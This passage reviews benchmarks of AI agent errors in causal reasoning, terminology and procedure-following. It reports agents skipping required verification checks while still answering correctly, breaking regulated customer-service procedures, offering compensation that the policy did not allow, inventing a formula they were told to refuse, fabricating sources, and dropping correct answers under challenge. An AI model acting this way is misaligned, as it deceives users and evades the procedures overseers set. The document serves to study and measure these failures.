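GPT-4o graded the answers, and its marks differed from those of three statistics doctoral students by an average of 11% of the maximum mark. This is a large gap, given that several models averaged below 20%. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't cover newer models.

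In a separate demonstration, Du and colleagues gave models data on the health effects of a drink called either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name every time, even when the data showed the opposite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. An agent that reaches a correct conclusion about a real product may have based it on the product's name instead of the data.

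*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving every variable a random name. Each agent must also collect its own data within a fixed budget. It can observe a simulated population or run experiments, which use more of the budget, by setting some variables and recording the results. It then has to name the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects. The results cover 13 models and 6,727 episodes, including 2,925 in which the effects were nonlinear.

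To identify a *direct* cause, an experiment must hold any intermediate causes fixed. Suppose managers lead firms to keep better accounts, and better accounts prevent defaults. A bank that assigned managers at random would see defaults fall, but only because of the accounts. It would have to hold the quality of the accounts fixed to see whether managers have any further effect. An agent that skips this step and names managers as a direct cause fails the test, although a bank could still reduce defaults by acting on its answer. This mistake is subtler than taking a correlation for a cause, and a taxonomy should label the two separately.

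To test interpretation separately from evidence collection, Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a finished dataset. The model found the exact set of direct causes in 14 of 15 cases when the experiments in the data held the other variables fixed, and in 9 when they did not. It was also poor at designing controlled experiments. When the researchers showed it the full causal structure and asked only for the size of each effect, it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

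Liu and colleagues conclude that 94.4% of the errors they could trace in the straight-line episodes, and 84.5% in the others, came from the design of experiments. But these figures depend heavily on ignoring the observations that the agents had bought. The simulated world has no hidden confounders, so an agent can find every direct cause by adjustment, without any experiment. Liu and colleagues ran that adjustment on the agents' data and recounted the errors, crediting an agent with the necessary evidence wherever the adjustment gave the right answer.

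| Where the error arose | Counting experiments only | Crediting observations already bought |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the variable | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Tested it without holding the others fixed | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| Used too small a sample | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Had the evidence but did not reach the right answer | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Submitted with the question still open | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The second count is an upper limit, because it includes the benefit of an analysis that the agents never ran. The first count suggests that agents need to learn experimental design, while the second suggests that they mostly need to analyse the data they have. The effect of giving them tools fits the second count better, since four basic statistical tools raised accuracy more than a budget 125 times as large did. A simple program that used only observations found the exact causes in 98.7% of trials, while six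 models pooled together did so in 33% on the same problems with a larger budget.

The breakdown also reflects one model more than agents in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 of the traced errors, and the next model made 134. Some newer models did far better. GPT-6 Astra found the exact causes in every case of one comparison and ran controlled experiments without being told to. On a harder set, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 36%. Three models that never ran controlled experiments started running them when given a written five-step procedure, but their accuracy still ranged from 40% to 87%.

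Models sometimes reached the correct answer by luck. The two weakest models in one comparison settled only 2% and 5% of the candidate causes with adequate experiments, yet named the exact set of causes in 13% and 33% of cases. Grading only the final answer would have overstated their causal skill. The problem is harder in practice than in this simulation, since banks and hospitals rarely record every factor that matters.

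### Recognising a flaw and accepting the claim anyway

An agent can know about confounding and still ignore it. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 5,147 short written cases that require no tools or calculation. Some describe sound evidence, such as a randomised trial. Others contain one of ten traps, including confounding, reverse causation and survivorship bias (drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be counted). In one trap case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. To answer well, the agent should not credit the ball and should ask how equally skilled players would score with different balls.

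On 1,360 cases where a correlation made a false claim tempting, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim in 17.3% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. A Claude model did best, though it is unclear which one. Geng and colleagues report 1.5% for Sonnet 3.5, while Chang's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports 0.9% for Sonnet 4.5 on what appears to be the same test.

The correct answer to all 1,360 cases is no, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. On a smaller set of half sound claims and half traps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both rejected every trap, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 60% of the sound claims, while GPT-5.2 accepted 90%. A developer who measured only how often a model accepts a mistaken cause would prefer the model that rejects more claims, even though it also rejects far more sound ones.

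Some models also gave up correct answers when challenged. Across 304 cases, challenging the models' first answers lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 96.7% to 27.3%, but GPT-5.2's only from 87.8% to 84.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 87.2% because it corrected all of its wrong answers and abandoned only a fifth of its right ones. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The most useful result for an error taxonomy comes from a test of five older models on 1,000 cases with traps. The models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they named it and still failed to reject the claim. Defining confounding in the instructions would not help a model that has just explained it correctly. The exact figures call for caution, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in this way in 55% of cases but supposedly accepted only 1.5% of the tempting claims in the larger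 test. The two tests use different cases and probably also score final answers differently.

Chang proposes a remedy called epistemic regret minimisation, which penalises a wrong belief about causes even when the agent's decision turns out well. The total penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{ep}} + \mu \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ measures failure at the task and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ measures inconsistency in the agent's map of causes. The new term, $R_{\text{ep}}$, is the gap between the effect the agent predicted for an intervention and the actual effect, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. In the loan example, an agent could approve only safe loans and still believe that managers prevent defaults. If it then assigned managers to some small firms and predicted a default rate of 2.8%, the observed rate of 10% would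 expose the error.

In the published experiment, which tests a much simpler idea, Chang took cases that models had answered wrongly and either asked "Are you sure?" or named the bias they had missed. GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of its errors after the general question and 77.6% after the specific hint. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% and 90.5%. GPT-5.2's figures are uncertain by about 12 points either way because it had made only about 50 errors. An accurate label can evidently help a model correct itself, but these hints came from the benchmark's answer key, and a deployed agent would need someone or something else to find the bias first.

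The answer key is not always reliable either. Of the six cases that every model failed, Chang marks three for review because the scenario describes the mechanism that the models cited. These three were also among the hardest to correct, possibly because the models were right.

### When a correlation is enough

Traders and lenders often make money from correlations that they cannot explain. Annotators using any taxonomy with a causal category could easily mark every such correlation as an error. If they do, they may penalise valid statistical signals, and agents may learn to invent mechanisms to go with them.

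A study of trading agents gives it some support. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents choose shares for a quarter at a time, using historical data. Each proposal had to include at least one claim about causes or risk, not just an association. Another model scored the reasoning on its logic, evidence, treatment of alternatives and causal soundness. Over 210 runs, this score barely correlated with total return (0.03) or risk-adjusted return (0.07). More detailed instructions raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84, but they overlapped heavily with the scoring rules, so part of the gain may reflect agents writing to match those rules.

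The study only weakly supports the claim that causal reasoning has no value in trading. Luck has a large effect on one quarter's returns, and the overall score mixes causal soundness with three other qualities. In one comparison, adding causal instructions raised the average quarterly excess return over the market from 0.65% to 1.12%. Huang and colleagues call this increase significant, but they used a p-value threshold of 0.15 for that comparison, looser than the usual 0.05.

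The better reply to the objection is that using a correlation is an error only when the agent claims more than the correlation supports. In the example with 2,000 borrowers, a firm with a manager is less likely to default than one without, if the bank knows nothing else about either. An agent can use the 2.8% rate to estimate next year's losses on those firms, and the estimate will hold as long as the bank keeps assigning managers in the same way. But the agent can't conclude from the correlation that assigning more managers will reduce losses.

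An annotator should therefore check the agent's recommendations as well as its wording. In the loan review, the agent advised the bank to assign a manager to the firm. That advice depends on managers preventing defaults, so it would have been a causal error even if the agent had written only that managers "are associated with" fewer defaults.

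## Controlled tests of terminology misuse

To test whether an agent uses a term correctly, researchers take the term's reference meaning from official standards, clinical vocabularies and company glossaries. In their experiments, a glossary mostly stops models from inventing terms but does less to stop them from choosing the wrong existing term.

### From a wrong term to a wrong decision

Suppose a firm has an EBITDA of £10 million and owes £5 million a year in loan payments. The bank's policy is the one from the loan review: cash available for debt must be at least 1.25 times the payments. An agent that treats EBITDA as cash gets a coverage of 2.0 and recommends the loan. But the firm also spends £4 million on investment, £1.5 million on tax and £1 million on working capital, such as stock:

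$$\frac{10 - 4 - 1.5 - 1}{5} = \frac{3.5}{5} = 0.7$$

The firm can't even make its payments, so the bank should refuse.

The firm needs £6.25 million of cash to pass, so mistakenly using EBITDA changes the decision only if the deductions exceed £3.75 million. With deductions of £3 million, the true coverage would be 1.4, and the bank would approve the loan with either figure.

Agents can misuse a term in four ways, and each needs a different check.

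| Error | What the agent does | Coverage | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong neighbouring term | Uses EBITDA instead of cash available for debt | 2.0 | Compare the term with the one in the policy |
| Right term, wrong definition | Defines cash available as EBITDA minus tax | 1.7 | Compare the formula with the policy's |
| Right definition, wrong context | Uses another lender's definition, which deducts only the £1 million of investment that replaces old machinery | 1.3 | Check whose definition it is and when it applied |
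| Invented term | Reports a "normalised coverage" that no policy or standard defines | None is correct | Search for the term in a glossary |

The three calculated figures all clear the bank's minimum. Legal concept confusion, such as treating apparent agency as unauthorised agency, is a neighbouring-term error.

### Borderline cases

*TERMJUDGE* (2026), a tool for scoring English–French translations of technical terms, has labels that help to separate these errors. A1 applies when the wrong word is an established term for a related concept, such as the French word for an earthquake used to translate "tremor", a volcanic vibration. A3 applies when specialists do not use the expression at all, as with "incorporation de mots" for "word embedding", which they call "plongement lexical". A7 covers an everyday word used in place of a term. An agent that writes "profit" where a policy specifies operating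 profit makes a similar mistake, but it fits none of the four errors exactly because the reader can't tell which definition the agent meant.

The tool's LLM judge also has to decide whether an unexpected wording is an error, because writers legitimately use synonyms and abbreviations. The same check would have been useful in FinGAIA, where reviewers objected to "market capitalization factor" in place of "Size factor".

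None of the labels covers a wrong definition or a definition from the wrong country, because translators seldom have to define terms. The penalties also don't suit tasks outside translation. They are 1 point for a neighbouring term and 4 for an untranslated one, but in a French loan memo, leaving "EBITDA" in English would do little harm, while confusing EBITDA with available cash could reverse the loan decision.

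Invented terms are hard to catch by judgement alone. *TERMJUDGE* compared the verdicts of its judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, with expert labels on geoscience translations and found that the model had accepted 40 of 65 invented terms. In one case, its output described the invented term as established in the field. Searching a glossary or a collection of specialist texts is a safer check.

### What a standard term covers

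Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested whether models can recognise a correct definition. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each. In 2,678 they deleted a qualifying phrase, and in 1,940 they replaced key words with related ones. They asked five models whether each definition was correct, and tested one of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

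| Model | True definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

A model that rejected everything would average 50%, so most of these models were worse at telling correct definitions from altered ones than their high rejection rates suggest. All of them detected replaced words more often than missing phrases. Opus rejected 83.2% of the definitions with replaced words but only 48.4% of those with a phrase missing.

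The prompt may partly explain the low acceptance rates. The published version has a place for the definition but no separate one for the term. If the models did not see the term, they had to guess what was being defined, and some of their explanations did concern the wrong concept. Some of the false definitions are also debatable. Many engineers would accept the one that describes a "conversational" system without mentioning that the conversation is between a user and the system.

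Cases in which a model ignored its own explanation are more convincing, because the explanation shows that it had recognised the term. The standard defines demand paging as moving pages of data from auxiliary to main storage only when needed. Opus accepted a version that left out "to main storage", even though its explanation described pages being loaded into main memory. GPT-5.2 likewise supplied the missing "primary element" for standby redundancy, then approved the definition without it. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 of each model's wrong acceptances and found that the model had noticed or filled the gap in 31 of Opus's and 11 of those by GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

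This resembles the causal tests in which models identified a flaw in a claim and still accepted it. Similarly, if a policy summary left a deduction out of its definition of available cash, an agent might follow that definition even if it could state the full one. Newer models have since replaced all five models.

### General and specialist models

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found that UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained further on medical text, scored no higher than the general model on two tests of medical terminology. In the first test, the models read a medical note and chose a term's definition from five similar ones. The general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second test, the models decided whether a word in a note was jargon that a layperson would not understand.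 The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

UltraMedical tended to label ordinary words, such as "tablet" and "addiction", as jargon if they appeared in a medical note. This error accounts for 367 of the 368 cases in which UltraMedical was wrong and the general model was right. UltraMedical was also more overconfident than the general model.

Keng and Sun then looked inside the models by splitting the score for each possible answer into contributions from individual components:

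$$\text{logits} = \sum_j w_j\,(U_Y \cdot C_j)$$

Here $C_j$ is the output of component $j$, $U_Y$ converts that output into scores for the possible answers, and $w_j$ is the component's weight, normally 1. The components that mattered most were nearly the same in both models, so the medical training seems to have amplified existing components more than it moved knowledge of terms to new ones. Adjusting the weights raised UltraMedical's score from 53.1% to 56.1% and almost switched off two components that favoured the answer "jargon".

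They also ran a jargon test in materials science on the general model. Nine components ranked among the 50 most accurate in both materials science and medicine but not on an ordinary reading test, which suggests that the model has some general ability to recognise technical terms. The evidence is weak, because the best of the nine alone scored 76.9% in materials science but only 56.2% in medicine.

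The comparison covers one pair of small models, whose training differed in more than subject matter. It shows that a specialist model can be worse at jargon, but not that medical training generally makes models worse at it. Recognising jargon is also a different skill from using it correctly, so the test with five definitions is more relevant to the errors in the loan example.

### Lookups for medical codes

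*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on labelling phrases in hospital records with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. Working from memory and told which phrases to code, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right code for 45% of them and a real but wrong code for 41%. For the other 14%, it gave codes absent from the current US edition. Some of these were invented, and others were real codes used in the wrong context, either withdrawn or from other countries' editions.

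In another test, the models found the phrases themselves and then chose from five codes that a search had retrieved for each phrase. Absent codes almost disappeared. Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave one, and GPT-5.2 gave none. But only 16% to 20% of the models' choices matched the answer key. Some mismatches may come from the models' choice of phrases or from a search that missed the right code. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a rival coding system, and they used that system to help build the answer key, so the key favours that system's level of detail.

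In the remaining errors, the model often chooses a term closely related to the correct one. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a model that coded "difficulty walking" for a patient whose record already gave the cause, a displaced disc. Both codes exist, so a search of the codebook would not reveal the mistake. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) likewise notes that its lookup can guarantee that a code exists, but not that the patient has the condition.

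Lookups work much better when names vary little. In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025), an agent with a lookup tool succeeded on all 48 drug names tested. Without the tool, it failed on all 48, giving five identifiers that did not exist and 43 that belonged to other concepts.

### Glossaries for business data

Business terms are harder to look up because each company defines its own. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave three models a short document defining the measures in a retail database. With the document, the models answered about 68% of 100 questions correctly, up from 46–51% without it. The researchers work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions.

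In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) counted errors by type for a simulated group of car dealers, where "service revenue" includes only closed repair orders from retail customers at active dealers, among other conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 left out required conditions in 78% of questions when it saw only the database's structure, and in none when it also had the definitions. The model could not have guessed most of these rules, so the 78% reflects missing information more than a poor grasp of the terms.

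With the definitions, the model still got only half of the answers right. The full GROUND system, which also checks each query before running it, got 95% right. Pillai credits enforcement for much of the improvement, but the full system also gave the model information on which tables to join and which data each user could see. The checks led to a revision for only 9 of 82 questions, so this information probably accounts for most of the gain.

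Undefined terms remained a problem. On real vehicle-safety data, Opus 4.8 was supposed to refuse any measure the glossary did not define, but in all three runs it made up a formula for "year-over-year change". Many analysts would accept the formula, but a model that assumes the usual definition without asking could do the same with a term the company uses differently.

Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOnto*, provide better evidence for enforcement because both of their conditions used the same ontology, a structured record of concepts, formulas and the data behind them. When the model read the ontology and wrote a query directly, it handled 51.4% of requests correctly. In the full system, the agent first wrote a plan that referred to ontology entries, and the plan became a query only if it passed a check against those entries. This raised the figure to 95.9%. Silent errors, in which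 a query runs normally but gives a wrong result or answers a request it should not, fell from 50.9% to 5.5%. Not all of these were term errors, since a quarter of the 606 requests called for a clarifying question or a refusal.

Translation gives a similar result on a smaller scale. In *TERMJUDGE*, adding glossary terms to the prompt cut wrong-term errors from 11.7% to 8.4% in research papers and from 18.6% to 9.3% in talks. But in *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025), adding domain knowledge lowered the share of good answers, possibly because some of it was irrelevant.

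### From question answering to agents

Tests without tools probably overstate how often an agent with a good glossary would invent a term. They better show whether it would recognise that it needs the glossary. A model that fills a gap from memory, as GPT-5.2 did with standby redundancy, is unlikely to look the term up.

A model's stated confidence does not reliably warn of errors. In *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026) asked four models for the French equivalents of 160 technical terms and found that they often reported high confidence in wrong answers. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to support each term with a source and an example sentence, it made up every sentence and most of the sources. The model had no way to search, so a lookup tool could help, provided that someone checks each quotation against its source.

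AgentOnto and GROUND supply the definitions automatically, so neither measures whether an agent would look one up unprompted. An agent can also use the wrong term despite having the right instructions, as the seven spreadsheet agents did when they confused a share capital balance with a cash flow. In the loan review, the agent had read the bank's policy before it divided EBITDA by the loan payments. A glossary would have given it little new information, but requiring it to compare its formula with the policy's could have stopped the approval.

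## Controlled tests of omitted and misordered steps

A required comparison prevents an error only if the agent makes it before acting. Process errors are easier to test for than mistaken causes or misused terms, because a trace records which tools the agent called and in what order. A program can often find a missing step without judging the agent's reasoning. The hard parts are turning a manual written for people into rules that a program can apply, and deciding which violations matter.

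### From a written rule to a check

When a customer reports an error in an electronic payment, a US bank may ask for written confirmation. If it does, Regulation E, the federal rule on such payments, requires the bank to tell the customer at the time of the report and to say where to send the confirmation. Suppose the bank gives its agent a simplified rule that it must not file a dispute until the customer has received this notice. In the two traces below, a cash machine paid out $60 but took $100 from the customer's account.

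| Event | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer reports the error by phone | Customer reports the error by phone |
| 2 | Agent looks up the withdrawal | Agent looks up the withdrawal |
| 3 | Agent gives the notice | Agent drafts the dispute |
| 4 | Agent drafts the dispute | Customer confirms the draft |
| 5 | Customer confirms the draft | Bank's software files the dispute |
| 6 | Bank's software files the dispute | Agent gives the notice |

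Both traces end with the same dispute on file. To tell them apart, a program can test this condition, where $e_j$ is the event at position $j$:

$$\forall j\,\bigl(e_j = \text{file} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, i<j:\; e_i = \text{notice}\bigr)$$

Every filing must have a notice somewhere before it. In Trace A, the filing is event 6 and the notice is event 3, so the trace passes. In Trace B, the filing is event 5 and none of the first four events is a notice, so the trace fails. A trace with no notice at all would also fail, so the program has to search the rest of the trace to tell an omitted step from a late one.

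The order rule is not enough by itself, because a trace in which nobody files anything also passes. A fuller check of this task has four parts:

- Required events: the agent gives the notice and the bank files the dispute.
- Order: the notice comes before the filing.
- Condition: the duty applies only if the customer reported the error orally and the bank requires written confirmation.
- Forbidden action: the agent does not promise the customer a refund.

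*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language of this kind for tool calls, with two types of order rule. A conditional rule passes if the action never happens, like the formula above. A positive rule passes only if both actions happen in the right order at least once. An agent that filed a dispute, gave the notice and filed the dispute again would pass the positive rule, even though the first filing came too early. Catching that error requires the conditional rule.

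### False passes in regulated customer service

A test that checked only the filed dispute would count Trace B as a success. Trace B is a false pass, a run that reached the right outcome but broke or skipped the required procedure. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common false passes are in 120 customer-service tasks, 20 each from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses the company's tools.

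The researchers wrote 53 "rule cards" from published regulations. Each card cites its source and states when the duty applies, what the agent must do and what evidence should appear in the trace. Programs check the order of events, the agent's permissions and whether the filed details match what the customer confirmed. An LLM judge checks what the agent wrote, for example whether it promised a result it could not guarantee. A run passes on process only if it passes both kinds of check.

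Seven models completed 840 runs. They reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs but passed on both outcome and process in only 13.8%, so about four in five runs with the right outcome were false passes that failed on process.

| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
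| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |

Removing the false passes moves GPT-5.4 from fifth place to second and DeepSeek V4 Flash from joint first to fifth. The exact places are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once, and only six of the 21 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. Sectors differed more sharply. In banking, agents reached the right outcome in 94.3% of runs, but both reached it and followed the procedure in 5.7% of runs.

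The LLM judge alone was responsible for 329 of the 466 false passes, so the results depend heavily on its accuracy. A software engineer labelled 120 traces from GPT-5.4 mini and agreed with the judge on 88% of them (kappa 0.69). The judge was slightly more lenient, passing 33 traces where the engineer passed 27, so harsh judging probably did not cause the high rate. But the researchers had used the same traces to refine the judge, so the agreement is higher than it would be on new ones. Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra raised GLM-5.1's full passes from 21.7% to 28.3% but did not reverse the order of any two models.

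All violations also count equally in the false-pass rate, because a single failed item fails the run even if the judge rates it as minor. In one insurance run, the agent submitted the correct request for a review of a total loss but never checked whether the person reporting the loss had the authority to do so, which is a serious omission. The judge also made a more debatable objection, that the agent had given the required notices with its first draft but had not properly carried them over to the corrected one. Either fault alone would have made the run a false pass.

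A single scoring rule can also largely determine the results. When Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 file requests itself, its full-pass rate fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, mostly because the scoring rules still prohibited agents from filing. Without the checks on who files and how, the rate was 18.3%.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) provides independent evidence that such violations are real. It describes 32 airline-service runs in which GPT-5 earned full marks but an LLM judge found a violation. A review confirmed 30 of these cases. In some, the agent had offered compensation that the airline's policy did not allow.

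### Skipped steps and wrong order

Writing rule cards by hand is slow, and a long manual may contain hundreds of rules. MANTRA automates the work by having a language model translate the manual twice. A sampling program picks passages from the manual, favouring those that earlier tasks have not covered. The language model invents a task involving these passages and writes checks for it. Separately, it writes a model of the procedure, which lists the conditions required before each tool call and the changes that follow. A logic solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for a trace of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the model of the procedure give different results.

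In one example, an office manual requires staff to check the stock before sending someone to fetch an item from the warehouse. When the request was for a monitor, the first set of checks required both calls but didn't specify their order. The solver found a trace with the warehouse call before the stock call. This trace passed the checks but violated the model of the procedure, so the system added the missing order rule and ran the solver again.

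The final set contains 285 of the 703 generated tasks and is based on six manuals of up to 16,644 words. The solver can establish only that the two translations agree within 16 calls. GPT-5.4 wrote both, so if it misread a passage the same way twice, the solver would not detect the mistake. Anand and colleagues read all the tasks that had passed the automatic checks and found no such case, though they removed a few for other faults.

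They ran six mostly small models on every task five times and sorted the 10,895 failed checks.

| What went wrong | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent never made the call that an order rule refers to | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted options | 1% |

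Omission was far more common than wrong order, and most of the omitted calls were lookups. In one task, a customer wanted to swap an item in a shop order. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6 36B looked up the customer, the order and both items, found that the order could no longer be changed, and did not change it. Two smaller models looked up only the order before going on to change it, also in all five attempts. Each of those runs failed several checks, for the skipped lookups and for the forbidden change, so the shares count some mistakes more than once. A call with the wrong inputs also counts as a missing call.

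*AgentLTL* (2026), which expresses procedures in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about order), reports the opposite pattern, with most violations in the order of tools. The two findings may be compatible, because an order rule fails both when a step comes late and when it never comes, and MANTRA classes the second case as a missing call. A taxonomy should do the same, because a developer can fix a late step by rearranging the plan but has to find out why the agent left a step out.

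### Right answers without the required checks

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) is the largest set of business procedures, with 2,411 tasks in 12 domains, including dangerous-goods handling, patient intake and aircraft inspection. Industry experts wrote the procedures. A language model produced the tools and data, and experts checked them. Some procedures contain irrelevant detail or come with several tools that seem to do the same job, as real ones often do.

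In the first version of *SOP-Bench* (2025), which covered ten domains, two agent designs completed 27% and 48% of tasks on average. In the 2026 version, Claude 4 Opus scored 72.4% and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 63.3%, both running in ReAct. Stronger models have since replaced both. These scores depend on the final output, so they don't show whether the agent followed the procedure, which is what the benchmark is meant to test.

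Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this on four open-weight models, running 15,475 trials on 13 of the procedures. In one condition, the agent received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server revealed one step at a time and waited for the agent to report it done before revealing the next. The wording was the same in both conditions.

In a "know your business" task, the agent verifies a company's identity before a firm deals with it. When the agents could see the whole procedure, they bypassed the prescribed checks in 31% to 49% of their correct answers. The table gives the counts for 90 cases per model.

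| Model | Correct, whole procedure | Of these, bypassed the checks | Correct, one step at a time | Of these, bypassed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |

Schabert and Peters write that the agents reached these answers without running a single prescribed verification tool. But their measure counts an agent as bypassing the procedure if it called fewer than half of the expected tools, so some of these agents may have run one or two. The measure also ignores the order of the calls and their inputs, so an agent that called only half of the expected tools, and in the wrong order, would count as following the procedure.

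Revealing one step at a time nearly eliminated the bypassed checks, but it also reduced the number of correct answers. Across the four models, correct answers fell from 259 to 178, while correct answers that followed the procedure rose from 147 to 175. Most of the lost correct answers that had skipped checks were therefore not replaced by correct answers that followed the procedure.

The loss was smaller over the 12 procedures in the main comparison. An agent counted as following a procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools.

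| Model | Followed the procedure | Correct and followed it | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |

Only the smallest model, Ministral, showed a clear increase in correct answers that also followed the procedure. It could carry out single steps but often lost its place in a long document. The three larger models gave fewer correct answers overall, and each run cost two to three times as much because the agent reprocessed the growing conversation at every step.

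Showing an agent one step at a time helps with some procedures and hurts with others. In a task on detecting faked web traffic, where agents had often ignored the procedure, the share of correct answers that followed it rose by 40 points on average. That share fell by 22 points in video classification, which has many branches, and by 14 points in the harder of two tasks on referral fraud. An agent that sees only one step can't look ahead to see which branch it will need. It also can't notice that the procedure is badly written. In an early version of the customer-service procedure, the rule for escalating a case came before the rule for closing a resolved one, so agents escalated cases that they should have closed.

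The improvement in following procedures is partly built in, since the server withholds the next step until the agent reports the current one. It also depends on the threshold. If an agent must call every expected tool, the share that followed the procedure falls from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. The result is most convincing for Ministral. (MENTOR, a different system, checks steps while the agent runs.)

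Before the main experiment, the researchers rewrote the procedures to name the exact tools and thresholds and to mark each duty with "MUST". This raised DeepSeek's correct answers from 61% to 83%, but it also raised the share of those answers reached by bypassing the procedure, from 0.3% to 5.1%. The clearer rules apparently let the model work out some answers without looking anything up.

The other comes from a package-inspection task that the researchers excluded because its barcode tool was faulty. The tool decided whether a barcode matched by testing whether the order number was even, and it disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. Agents that saw the whole procedure often ignored the tool and read the answer from the input data. They got 57% right, compared with 45% for agents that followed the steps, so a developer who saw only the scores would have preferred the agents that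 often skipped the barcode check.

### Reading without acting, and acting without reading

All of these tests give the agent a procedure. Office instructions are often much vaguer, and in *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested how agents handle vague instructions. They built four sets of public-service files on a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a river-monitoring programme. Each set contained unfinished work, such as a review waiting for a decision. Ten models, most of them small or from 2025 and earlier, completed 2,400 runs.

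With open instructions such as "Do what you want", agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but wrote something, useful or not, or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In most runs they kept rereading files until they reached the limit. When told to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%.

Only the second failure is clearly a process error, because an agent can't summarise a budget it hasn't opened, even if the instruction doesn't list reading as a step. Describing the file names might have seemed to satisfy the loose instruction, which may explain some of the unread records. In the first failure, no rule required the agents to act on an open invitation, and in 32.4% of those runs they stated that they needed an instruction. They had no way to ask for one, so the test recorded a sensible question as inaction.

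A more realistic instruction, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", changed little for nine of the models. They read the records in 90% of runs and produced something in 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, worked on at least one unfinished task in 87% of its runs, but in 35% of runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

A test that penalises only bad output will therefore favour agents that do nothing. The researchers' university used the results to choose Mistral Small as an assistant for advising applicants because none of its files contradicted the records, although it had produced something in only 3.3% of its open-ended runs. Mistral Small may be a reasonable choice if the assistant will always receive clear questions, but the absence of contradictions is little evidence that it will do the work.

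### When a skipped step is redundant

Some skipped steps do no harm. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks, and finds at least one broken rule in 48 of them. In one typical violation, the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. In another, it added $248 and $259 itself when its instructions required a calculator, and got the right total, $507. Counting such a run as a failure arguably measures obedience more than the quality of the work.

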